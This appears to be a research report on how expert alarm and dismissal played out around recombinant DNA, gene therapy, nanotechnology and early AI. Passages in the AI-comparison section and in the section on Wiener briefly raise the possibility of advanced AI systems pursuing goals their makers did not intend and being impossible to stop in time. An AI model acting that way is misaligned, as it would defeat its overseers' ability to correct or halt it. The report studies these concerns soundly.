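Berg and Singer describe the episode as a success for caution, in which governments adopted strict rules while scientists knew little about the modified organisms and relaxed them as knowledge accumulated. The historian Susan Wright (2016) disagrees in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. After studying policy papers from the United States and Britain, she concluded that the dispute was settled "not through the resolution of technical problems" but through the power of interested parties, among them governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists.

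Part of her case is that the debate came to cover fewer risks. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues worried about toxins, antibiotic resistance, tumor viruses and effects they could not foresee. By 1977 the discussion was about whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and people treated the reassuring answer as if it settled the other concerns too. It left open whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, what might happen to a laboratory worker who swallowed it, and how other organisms would behave with the same genes. These were reasonable questions, since in experiments by the physician Stuart Levy, strains that their designers thought disabled survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

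Wright can also point to the timing. Drug companies were seeking changes to the US rules by November 1976, and officials at the department that oversaw NIH met the industry's trade association in October 1978, ten weeks before the rules were relaxed. In Britain, trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory group, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy even though scientists in both countries had the same evidence. After that, worries about international competition grew and the two policies converged.

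The convergence also fits the participants' view, because the reassuring results from Falmouth and the polyoma experiments reached both countries at about the same time. Interests alone don't explain how the affair began either. The signatories of the 1974 letter had strong professional reasons to continue, but they stopped. Some interests also favored restraint, since scientists who wanted to keep politicians out had reason to show that they could police themselves.

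The participants' argument is stronger on K-12 itself, because specialists had relevant experiments and decades of experience with the strain, and they were right. Wright is more persuasive about how far people stretched that conclusion. Fredrickson gives her some support. He notes that one panel's report at Asilomar already contained calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Important evidence therefore existed before the strict rules, but it became persuasive only after the rules were in place and the burden of keeping them was plain. People may still have been right to change their minds, but the evidence alone does not explain why they did so when they did.

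The later safety record supported the people who had thought the risk small. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Berg and Singer reported the same in 1995, adding that species turned out to exchange DNA in nature, which removed much of the fear of breaching a natural barrier. However, scientists at the time of Asilomar were too optimistic about how soon important products would arrive, because manipulating genes for useful purposes was harder than it looked.

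The record covers only the experiments people did, at first under rules that forbade the most worrying ones, and it does not show that genetic engineering is always harmless. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that would normally have resisted it, including some the researchers had vaccinated. This was a case, in a virus rather than K-12, of the unpredictable activity that biologists had warned about in 1973.

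Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar must ignore both the medical benefits that followed and the absence of disasters, since nobody there could have known of either. By that standard, the 1974 letter looks sensible. The signatories gave no probability and named no date. They asked for time to investigate, which delayed the work they wanted to defer by about seven months. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend, because they kept some researchers waiting years for scarce high-containment laboratories. It is generally hard to tell an averted harm from a false alarm, but in this case experiments answered much of the question.

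Berg and Singer say that the Asilomar organizers deliberately set aside the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications seemed too speculative. A letter urging more public participation circulated in the hall but got no formal discussion. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that Asilomar's lasting legacy is its model of scientists governing their own work, more than any particular rule. Wright's account suggests that this matters because the people who define the danger also decide which evidence will count as an answer to it.

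### Gene therapy: promise, collapse and return

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus called a vector. In this field the cycle began with promises. In September 1990 a team at NIH treated Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl whose immune system did not work because she lacked a single enzyme. Her health improved, but she was also taking the missing enzyme as a drug, so it was hard to say how much the new genes had helped. Supporters nevertheless spoke of a revolution in medicine, reasoning that if one faulty gene caused a disease, supplying a good copy ought to cure it.

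By 1995 researchers had approval for more than 100 gene therapy trials in the United States, and NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel led by the physicians Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to review the investment. The panel reported that December that no trial had definitively shown that the treatment worked. It blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling the results, which had led the public to think the field was far more advanced than it was, and recommended more basic research on vectors and on the diseases themselves. The panel's assessment held up well as a forecast. It identified the problems that took the next 15 years to fix, and it did not predict that gene therapy would fail.

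Trials continued, and in September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disease that he controlled with diet and drugs, volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused a modified cold virus into the artery that supplies his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. Investigators found that the team had not properly told regulators about serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had founded a company with a financial interest in the work. When NIH then asked other researchers using the same kind of virus for their records, it found that they had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, so even an expert trying to judge the field fairly would have had incomplete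 data.

In April 2000 a team led by Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and Alain Fischer in Paris reported gene therapy's first clear success, which had given working immune systems to infants born without them. In 2002 one of the treated children developed leukemia, and a second case followed within months. The virus used to deliver the therapeutic gene had inserted it next to a gene that can drive cancer. In all, four children in the French trial developed leukemia and one of them died, while most of the others survived with working immune systems. Regulators in several countries suspended trials.

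Investors and large drug companies retreated from gene therapy, partly because of Gelsinger's death and the leukemia cases and partly because biotechnology shares in general fell sharply from 2000. The few researchers who remained kept working on better vectors, as the 1995 panel had advised. Some turned to a family of small viruses that provoke milder immune reactions and seldom insert themselves into the patient's DNA. Others redesigned the viruses that do insert themselves so that they were less likely to switch on neighboring genes.

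European regulators later approved a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism in 2012 and, in 2016, one for the enzyme deficiency that DeSilva had. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that often killed infants, in 2019. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, where Gelsinger died, used a customized gene edit to treat a baby whose disorder was closely related to Gelsinger's.

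The backlash was therefore also a poor forecast. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) records a prediction made at the low point. In 2003 the British government promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy research and suggested that regulators might license treatments within five to ten years. Critics called the plan overly optimistic, and the French leukemia cases made that easy to believe. The first European approval came nine years later, within the government's predicted range.

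Still, the pessimists were partly right. The 2012 treatment failed commercially, and its maker withdrew it after five years. An investor who left in 2000 avoided more than a decade of waiting, and a patient who believed the promises of 1990 would have waited even longer. Most critics gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score the accuracy of their pessimism. But they were wrong to treat the failure of particular vectors as the failure of gene therapy itself. The dangers also remain. In 2025 two teenage boys with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an approved gene therapy.

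### Who paid for the hype

Brown follows similar promises through genomics. Like Joly, he thinks that grand promises feed grand fears. He borrows van Lente's account of why expectations can collapse abruptly. As doubts grow, advocates have to promise more to keep their supporters, until they can't keep it up. On this account, the biggest promises may come shortly before a collapse, which is a reason to distrust them most when the evidence is getting worse.

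Ordinary savers bore much of the loss in Iceland, where the company deCODE planned to search the population's medical and genetic records for the causes of disease. The government wanted ordinary Icelanders to be able to buy shares before the company was listed, and many put in large sums on an unregulated market. Some of them had also given the company blood samples. By 2002 the listed shares had lost more than nine-tenths of their original value. deCODE went bankrupt in 2009, but its scientists kept finding genes linked to disease, and the drug company Amgen bought the business in 2012 for $415 million. The sale did not help the Icelanders who had bought shares at the highest prices.

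The promises also disappointed patients. In a discussion group that Brown ran with Mike Michael, people with Parkinson's disease described friends bringing them news of the latest breakthrough, which they would read about and then never hear of again. One said it would be far better psychologically if researchers kept announcements out of the general press until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. These patients still followed the research, but they had learned to discount the news.

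Some critics of the hype also overstated their case. Brown quotes a 2002 warning by the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield that the public "will soon stop listening" and that genomics would lose the support it needed. Tens of millions of people have since paid companies to read part of their DNA. Caulfield may have been right about particular promises, but he predicted the public's interest in the field poorly.

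### What the cases can teach about AI

*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written with AI in mind, considers how concrete the danger of recombinant DNA was before people became concerned about it. It was fairly concrete, since a critic could describe how a tumor virus's genes might go into a bacterium, the bacterium might get into someone's gut, and the person might fall ill. Researchers could test steps in this sequence cheaply, with mice and weakened bacteria in a sealed room, and a bad result would have harmed a few animals. They tested the same strain that laboratories used, so the results stayed valid from one year to the next.

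Some claims about AI can be tested in the same way. If someone warns that a model can help an amateur break into a computer network, testers can give the model a network built for the purpose and see what happens. Hubinger and Christiano's central fear can't be tested this way because it concerns systems more capable than any yet tested. Good behavior in a weaker model is evidence about a stronger one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and companies replace their models every few months. No experiment tests this fear the way the polyoma experiments on mice tested fears about recombinant DNA. The quick and mostly correct reassurance of the 1970s is therefore a weak precedent for dismissing the fear, and the false alarm about K-12 is equally weak evidence that insiders' warnings are usually exaggerated.

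Wright's point about the shrinking question applies more easily to AI. When a company shows that its model cannot do one dangerous thing, officials under pressure to relax may take that as evidence that it cannot do others. The pressure is also greater now. University scientists raised the alarm in 1974, before there was much of a biotechnology industry, whereas AI developers already have enormous investments at stake when they assess their own products.

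Gene therapy is a better guide to judging capability claims. Experts can be right that a technology will work but badly wrong about when, and a disaster can reveal a fault that researchers then repair. The most reliable judgment came from reviewers who asked what had been shown and what was missing, without declaring the field a triumph or a fraud. But gene therapy is only one case, and other technologies that disappointed people never recovered. Its harms also struck a few patients at a time, so doctors could identify the cause, stop a trial and change the vector. That is a fair model for AI failures that injure individual users, but a catastrophe of the kind Coxon fears would leave no opportunity to repair the design and try again.

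## Why did the early fears about nanotechnology fade?

The early alarm about nanotechnology concerned machines that nobody had built, so researchers could not test them the way biologists could test feared bacteria on mice. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described these machines in his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He called them assemblers, devices of molecular size that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Drexler thought assemblers could bring abundance, much longer lives and the settlement of space, but he also warned that they threatened life on Earth.

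Both the promise and the threat came from self-copying. A single assembler would be too small to make anything useful, but its numbers could grow fast. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, after which both would build copies, and so on. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion assemblers. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although he pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before that. The danger therefore came from machines that could copy themselves using whatever they found, as bacteria do. If such machines escaped, they might turn every living thing into more of themselves, a scenario Drexler called "grey goo".

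### From science fiction to federal program

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traced the American field of nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and 327 newspaper stories. In the late 1980s, the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction. But they found the word useful, and by the mid-1990s many applied it to any research on structures up to about 100 nanometers (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter), which included much existing chemistry, physics and materials science.

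The broad definition also suited lobbyists. Congress was doubling the budget for medical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science policy lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get elected officials excited about those fields. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, told a congressional hearing in 1999 that "a golden new era" was about to begin. Drexler's book had first drawn him to the subject.

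In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending on the field. In his speech he recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's question about what would happen if we could arrange atoms one by one. Feynman's 1959 lecture posing the question had been largely forgotten until Drexler revived it. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to about $1.2 billion in 2005. In 2001, National Science Foundation officials forecast that products and services based on nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015.

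The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine on technology and society, argued that lawmakers who talked of nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's factories, not the stain-resistant trousers that were among the field's first products. Scientists had therefore raised money partly because of a vision that most of them rejected.

The fear began in April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Joy had known Drexler's ideas for years but had come to doubt that they would work soon. He changed his mind when a physicist told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical.

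That was a poor reason for Joy to change his mind. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) describes molecular electronics as a field with a long history of promising too much. As early as 1992 the physicist John Hopfield had complained of its "excess of imagination" and "deficiency of accomplishment". Its most impressive results came from Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, and in 2002 investigators found that he had fabricated data. Joy's alarm about harm rested partly on a claim about what the technology could do, made by people who had reason to exaggerate.

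### Could assemblers work?

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. A chemical reaction involves the atoms around the new bond as well as the two that join, so he reasoned that an assembler would have to control all of them at once. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit in the space because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

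*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange of letters that followed. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds keep the other atoms in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which make those proteins, build things precisely without fingers.

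Smalley accepted this but wrote that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or anything else that water would spoil. An assembler that used them would be limited to roughly what living things can make. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain neither enzymes nor water. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing the molecules together in the right orientation and keeping them away from everything else. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or a different target. Smalley thought that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires many atoms to move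 in a coordinated way. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

Neither man settled the matter. Drexler cited his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and computer studies, but no experiment in which a machine had built a tiny object by his method. He answered Smalley's questions about errors and broken parts by comparing his system to an ordinary factory with spare capacity, but that comparison assumes the chemistry works. Smalley did not engage with the calculations in *Nanosystems*. He was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents containing very little of it. He did not say how short a list would be too short. A few reliable reactions that built diamond, for example, might be enough to make many things.

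In the end, Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That did not follow, since engineers often lack a strategy for something that later turns out to be possible. But Drexler was asking governments to plan for a technology based on calculations, and Smalley could reasonably ask for more.

### Why the field pushed the vision out

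Smalley also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays. In nearly half of the essays, the students assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried.

His concern for the children was probably sincere, but he and his colleagues also had research budgets to protect. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and scientists feared that nanotechnology would be next. At the end of 2000 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block said that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, became a bestseller. In January 2003 a Canadian campaign group, ETC, published a critical report that drew on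 the futurists' fears. Newspapers soon linked Prince Charles to the grey goo scare, although he later denied using the phrase.

Granqvist and Laurila show how the people who had raised the alarm lost their place in the discussion. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote his ideas, testified to Congress on the social implications of nanotechnology. So did the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and long-term dangers dominated the hearing. That December the National Nanotechnology Initiative held a major workshop on the same subject. No futurists took part, and the report concentrated on the risks of materials, on inequality and on education. The Foresight Institute, which received no federal research money, began to play down self-replication and stress benefits. By 2005 its rewritten mission statement no longer mentioned dangers. The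 institute changed its message to be taken seriously, not because it had learned that the danger was small.

Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of narrowing the field to exclude his version because they feared that public concern would interfere with research funding. He had a personal grievance, but the record supports his claim about their motive. Smalley had publicly urged that the initiative go forward despite what he called a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream". Smalley's chemical objections still have to be judged on their merits, whatever his motive. Critics of AI companies make the opposite accusation, that alarm attracts money.

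Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, give journalists a larger part in the quarrel. They argue that magazines between research journals and the general press, such as the one that printed the letters, reduced complex uncertainties to two opposed views, and that the resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced research policy. In their account, Drexler and Smalley were each trying to define the field, and the editors were using both of them. The format left out the view that assemblers might be possible in a limited form after several decades of work.

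The two camps also disagreed about which time horizon mattered. *Time Matters* (Selin, 2006) draws on 17 interviews with people in and around the field. Some described nanotechnology as a business opportunity available now, others as a distant revolution, and one official observed that politicians were more willing than scientists to say when the benefits would come. Selin argues that the fight over who could speak for the field depended on these time horizons. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (Selin, 2007) describes people working to bring the term's meaning closer to the present, so that nanotechnology could begin to deliver on its promises. Once the term meant products on sale or nearly so, it no longer covered the machines that some warned might exist in 2040.

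### From robots to particles

While scientists were rejecting grey goo, they were also warning of a less dramatic danger. A material can behave differently when ground into extremely small particles, and some particles might harm the lungs or the environment. The British government responded to the publicity around Prince Charles by commissioning a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The working group, which reported in 2004, included social scientists, philosophers and campaigners as well as prominent scientists. It found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to focus on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat these as hazardous until researchers knew more.

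Some carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon rolled into extremely thin cylinders, are long, stiff and durable, like the asbestos fibers that cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and abdomen. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* describes two studies from 2008. Japanese researchers injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice missing one copy of a tumor-suppressing gene, and the mice developed mesothelioma. Critics objected that the dose, 3 milligrams per mouse, was very high and that these mice get cancer easily. Craig Poland and colleagues gave ordinary mice a sixtieth of that dose. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions within a week, and short ones did not. The study was too brief to show whether the lesions would turn into cancer.

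Researchers answered these objections with more experiments. The Japanese group reduced the dose in steps to a thousandth of the original, and 5 of the 20 mice given the smallest dose still developed mesothelioma (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2012, *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*). Others found no tumors after two years in rats given very short nanotubes, as Poland's result would predict. Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues compared four types in 500 rats and found that the straighter ones caused more tumors, and sooner (2014, *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*). In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and said it could not classify the others.

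Workers inhale nanotubes rather than having them injected into their abdomens, so these studies do not show how many people will fall ill. But within a few years they separated dangerous nanotubes from apparently safer ones, and manufacturers could act on the difference. No comparable experiment was available for grey goo. That made particles a better subject for regulators and a more comfortable one for nanotechnology researchers, who could study the problem with the same grants they were defending.

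### Was the public ever afraid?

The effort to calm the public assumed that people were frightened, or soon would be. Arie Rip doubted this in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). By a folk theory he means a pattern that people in a field believe they have seen, and act on, without checking it systematically. One such theory was that the public greets each new technology with "wow" and then turns to "yuck", as it supposedly had with genetically modified food. Rip thought that this misdescribed even the food controversy. The Soft Machines blog post *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, which summarizes his article, highlights insiders' dread that a film of *Prey* would set off a backlash, though the film never appeared. Rip's diagnosis was "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of public fear.

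Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005) report in *Imagining nanotechnology* that 50% of Americans thought nanotechnology would improve life and 35% did not know. Among Europeans, 29% expected an improvement and 53% did not know. Most of those who did not expect an improvement were unfamiliar with the subject rather than afraid of it.

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked American adults and leading nanotechnology researchers identically worded questions. They interviewed 1,015 adults by telephone and received postal answers from 363 researchers, chosen from the field's most cited authors. The response rates were about 31% for the adults and about 40% for the researchers. The public worried more about lost privacy, lost jobs, terrorism and an arms race, while scientists worried more about health and pollution. The Rose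 Sheet's *Nanotech worries scientists* reports that 30% of scientists and 20% of the public worried about new health problems, and 20% and 15% about new pollution. With samples of this size, the pollution gap is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce, but the health gap is stronger evidence of a real difference.

Self-replicating robots ranked last among the seven risks in the 2007 survey. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers saw them as a risk. The survey cannot show whether more people were worried in 2003, but it does show that few people had this fear after Joy's essay, a bestselling novel and a good deal of press coverage. The scientists were already worried about the right thing a year before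 the nanotube results.

Many in the field expected people to support nanotechnology as they learned about it, because those who claimed to know most about it also liked it best. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and others, reports an experiment testing this with some 1,800 Americans, in which some participants received balanced information about risks and benefits and the rest received none. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) summarize the results in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The information made those who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy more confident of the benefits, and made those who valued equality and community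 more worried about the risks. People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to belong to the first group, so their approval probably reflected their values as much as their knowledge.

In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the arguments to invented experts. Participants tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, regardless of his position, but their views converged when experts who seemed to share their values appeared on both sides. If that holds outside the laboratory, a dispute like Drexler and Smalley's will divide the public most when each side seems to speak for people with a particular set of values. Kahan and Rejeski caution that the experts were fictional and the conditions artificial.

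### How good was the case for dismissal?

Scientists had good reason to tell people that no self-replicating machine was about to escape. Nobody had built one, and Drexler expected this to take several generations of tools. The claim that such machines were impossible had much weaker support. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but Jones, a physicist who took part in these debates, says that most of its details had gone unexamined. The New Atlantis was right that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's proposal, but few qualified people had tried, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for it.

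In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council published the independent review that Drexler had wanted. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments to find out. The most careful official judgment therefore left the question open, but it came after the field had publicly treated the question as settled.

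The best argument against grey goo came from Drexler's side. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes how his design changed from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven, fed with pure industrial chemicals. Such a factory could not consume a forest if it broke down. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build machines able to live in the wild. That makes an accident unlikely whether or not Smalley was right about the chemistry, though someone might still build such machines as weapons.

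The evidence in 2003 therefore justified giving the extreme scenario a low priority, but it did not justify Smalley's certainty when he told people that "there will be no such monster". The fear faded because it lost its official audience, not because of an experiment or a calculation. The organizers of the field stopped inviting the people who held it, and most of the public had never been very interested.

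### What became of the promises

Whether the trillion-dollar forecast came true depends on how the market is defined. The consulting firm Lux Research estimated that sales of "nano-enabled" products passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early, but it counted the whole price of any product that contained a nanoscale part. BCC Research used a narrower definition and valued the market at about $26 billion in 2014. The forecasters' category was so broad that their forecast could hardly fail, so the $1 trillion figure is a poor measure of what the federal program achieved.

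Some nanoscale products have mattered a great deal. Computer chips have features a few nanometers thick, and the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19 reach cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometers across. But Jones points out that chipmakers had largely achieved their revolution before the promises about nanotechnology peaked, and that the sciences grouped under the label remained distinct. Other products disappointed. Bayer had planned to make carbon nanotubes on a large scale but gave up the business in 2013. By then, excitement had moved on to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, describe the excitement about graphene as a wave that passed through science, policy and markets rather than a cycle.

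Progress toward assemblers has been slow but real. In 2016 three chemists won the Nobel Prize for building molecular machines, including Fraser Stoddart, who had spoken at a Foresight conference in 1995. The following year a group in Manchester reported a molecule with a movable arm that could carry out a short programmed sequence of reactions on another molecule. The molecule works in a liquid, makes only a few small products and cannot copy itself. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease. That decade is more than half over and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so his date looks badly wrong. Drexler's claim that assemblers are possible has still been neither proved nor refuted.

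## How has AI itself moved between alarm and dismissal?

Nanotechnology went through one wave of alarm, whereas AI has gone through several waves of promise and alarm since the 1950s. For most of that time, AI gained and lost funding over claims about its capabilities. Warnings of harm are almost as old as those claims, but governments did little about them until 2023.

In 1960, experts made optimistic, alarmed and dismissive claims about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over any human function in an organization. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a fast machine a goal slightly different from the one they wanted and be unable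 to stop it in time. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had programmed a computer to play checkers, replied in the same journal that a machine has no intentions beyond those its programmer gives it.

Sponsors responded to promises like Simon's. Haigh points out that early AI produced little that businesses could sell, so researchers had to persuade a few government agencies that spectacular success was near. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review.

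Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its sponsors. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its promoters expected a practical system within about five years. In 1966 a committee set up by the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The chairman's letter introducing the report, ALPAC (1966), still recommended work on improving human translation with the help of machines, but the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless. According to Hutchins (1996), substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years, and interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The committee was right about the programs of 1966,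 but its readers were wrong to dismiss the whole field, since machine translation is now an everyday tool.

### The perceptron dispute

The perceptron was an early neural network, a machine that learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, presented it in Washington in July 1958 with the US Navy's research office, which funded it. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and was right 97 times out of 100.

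A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong output, it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights could do a task, this procedure would find one. His rival Marvin Minsky, of MIT, did not believe this at first, but later accepted that it was mathematically correct and began to ask which tasks no weights could do.

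One such task is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then a and b must each exceed t for the machine to answer yes when only one input is on. It must answer no when both are off, so t must be at least 0. It must also answer no when both are on, so a + b must not exceed t. But if a and b each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The requirements contradict each other, so no amount of training can teach the machine this task. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

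A network with a second layer can do the task easily, but in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train one. Minsky and Papert judged that adding layers would probably not help much. They had not proved this, but many people took their book as proof that neural networks were a dead end.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed the participants and found a more complicated sequence than the usual story, in which Rosenblatt exaggerated, Minsky and Papert refuted him, and the money stopped. Rosenblatt had acknowledged his machine's limits and complained that the press had behaved like "happy bloodhounds". Before Minsky and Papert's book appeared, two other leading groups had given up on neural networks, and Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funds for the Navy, recalled that ARPA could give millions but that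 Rosenblatt "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical uses. If Denicoff was right, Rosenblatt missed out on funding partly because he promised ARPA too little.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official verdict against neural networks resulted from the rise of a rival approach, symbolic AI, which programs a computer to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Researchers rewrote the history of the dispute once neural networks returned. Experts had dismissed the whole approach because of proofs about its simplest version, and some of them were competing with its researchers for funds. Olazaran's account is also biased. He assumed from the start that technical merit cannot explain who wins a scientific dispute, yet his evidence shows that perceptrons had a serious unsolved problem. He also did his American interviews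 in 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and their supporters had reason to feel vindicated. Back-propagation, a method for training networks with many layers, had spread in the 1980s, and today's leading AI systems are very large networks trained with it.

Minsky did not reject all large promises. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being", and would then teach itself until its powers were "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this. Charles Rosen, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute had built the robot described in the article, told Olazaran that the article contained much "rubbish" but had brought his group a lot of notoriety. Olazaran thinks it helped them get funding.

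### The Lighthill report

In Britain, AI's main critic was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids. He reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, presented the view of a "lay person after two months" of reading, letters and conversation. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but he saw little value in the work meant to connect them, such as attempts to build general-purpose robots.

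Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten choices at each step, must check ten billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. Lighthill praised SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that answered typed questions about toy blocks, but added, "One swallow does not make a summer." Winograd later said that SHRDLU's published dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program had never worked reliably.

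Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him at the outset. Haigh writes that the council's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's leading center for AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) leaves open how much the steering influenced Lighthill. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so he might have reached the same conclusion without it.

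AI researchers objected loudly. John McCarthy, who helped name the field, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. Michie protested for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. But Agar noticed that Lighthill's map of the field closely resembled one Michie had drawn in 1964, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a doubtful bridge between them.

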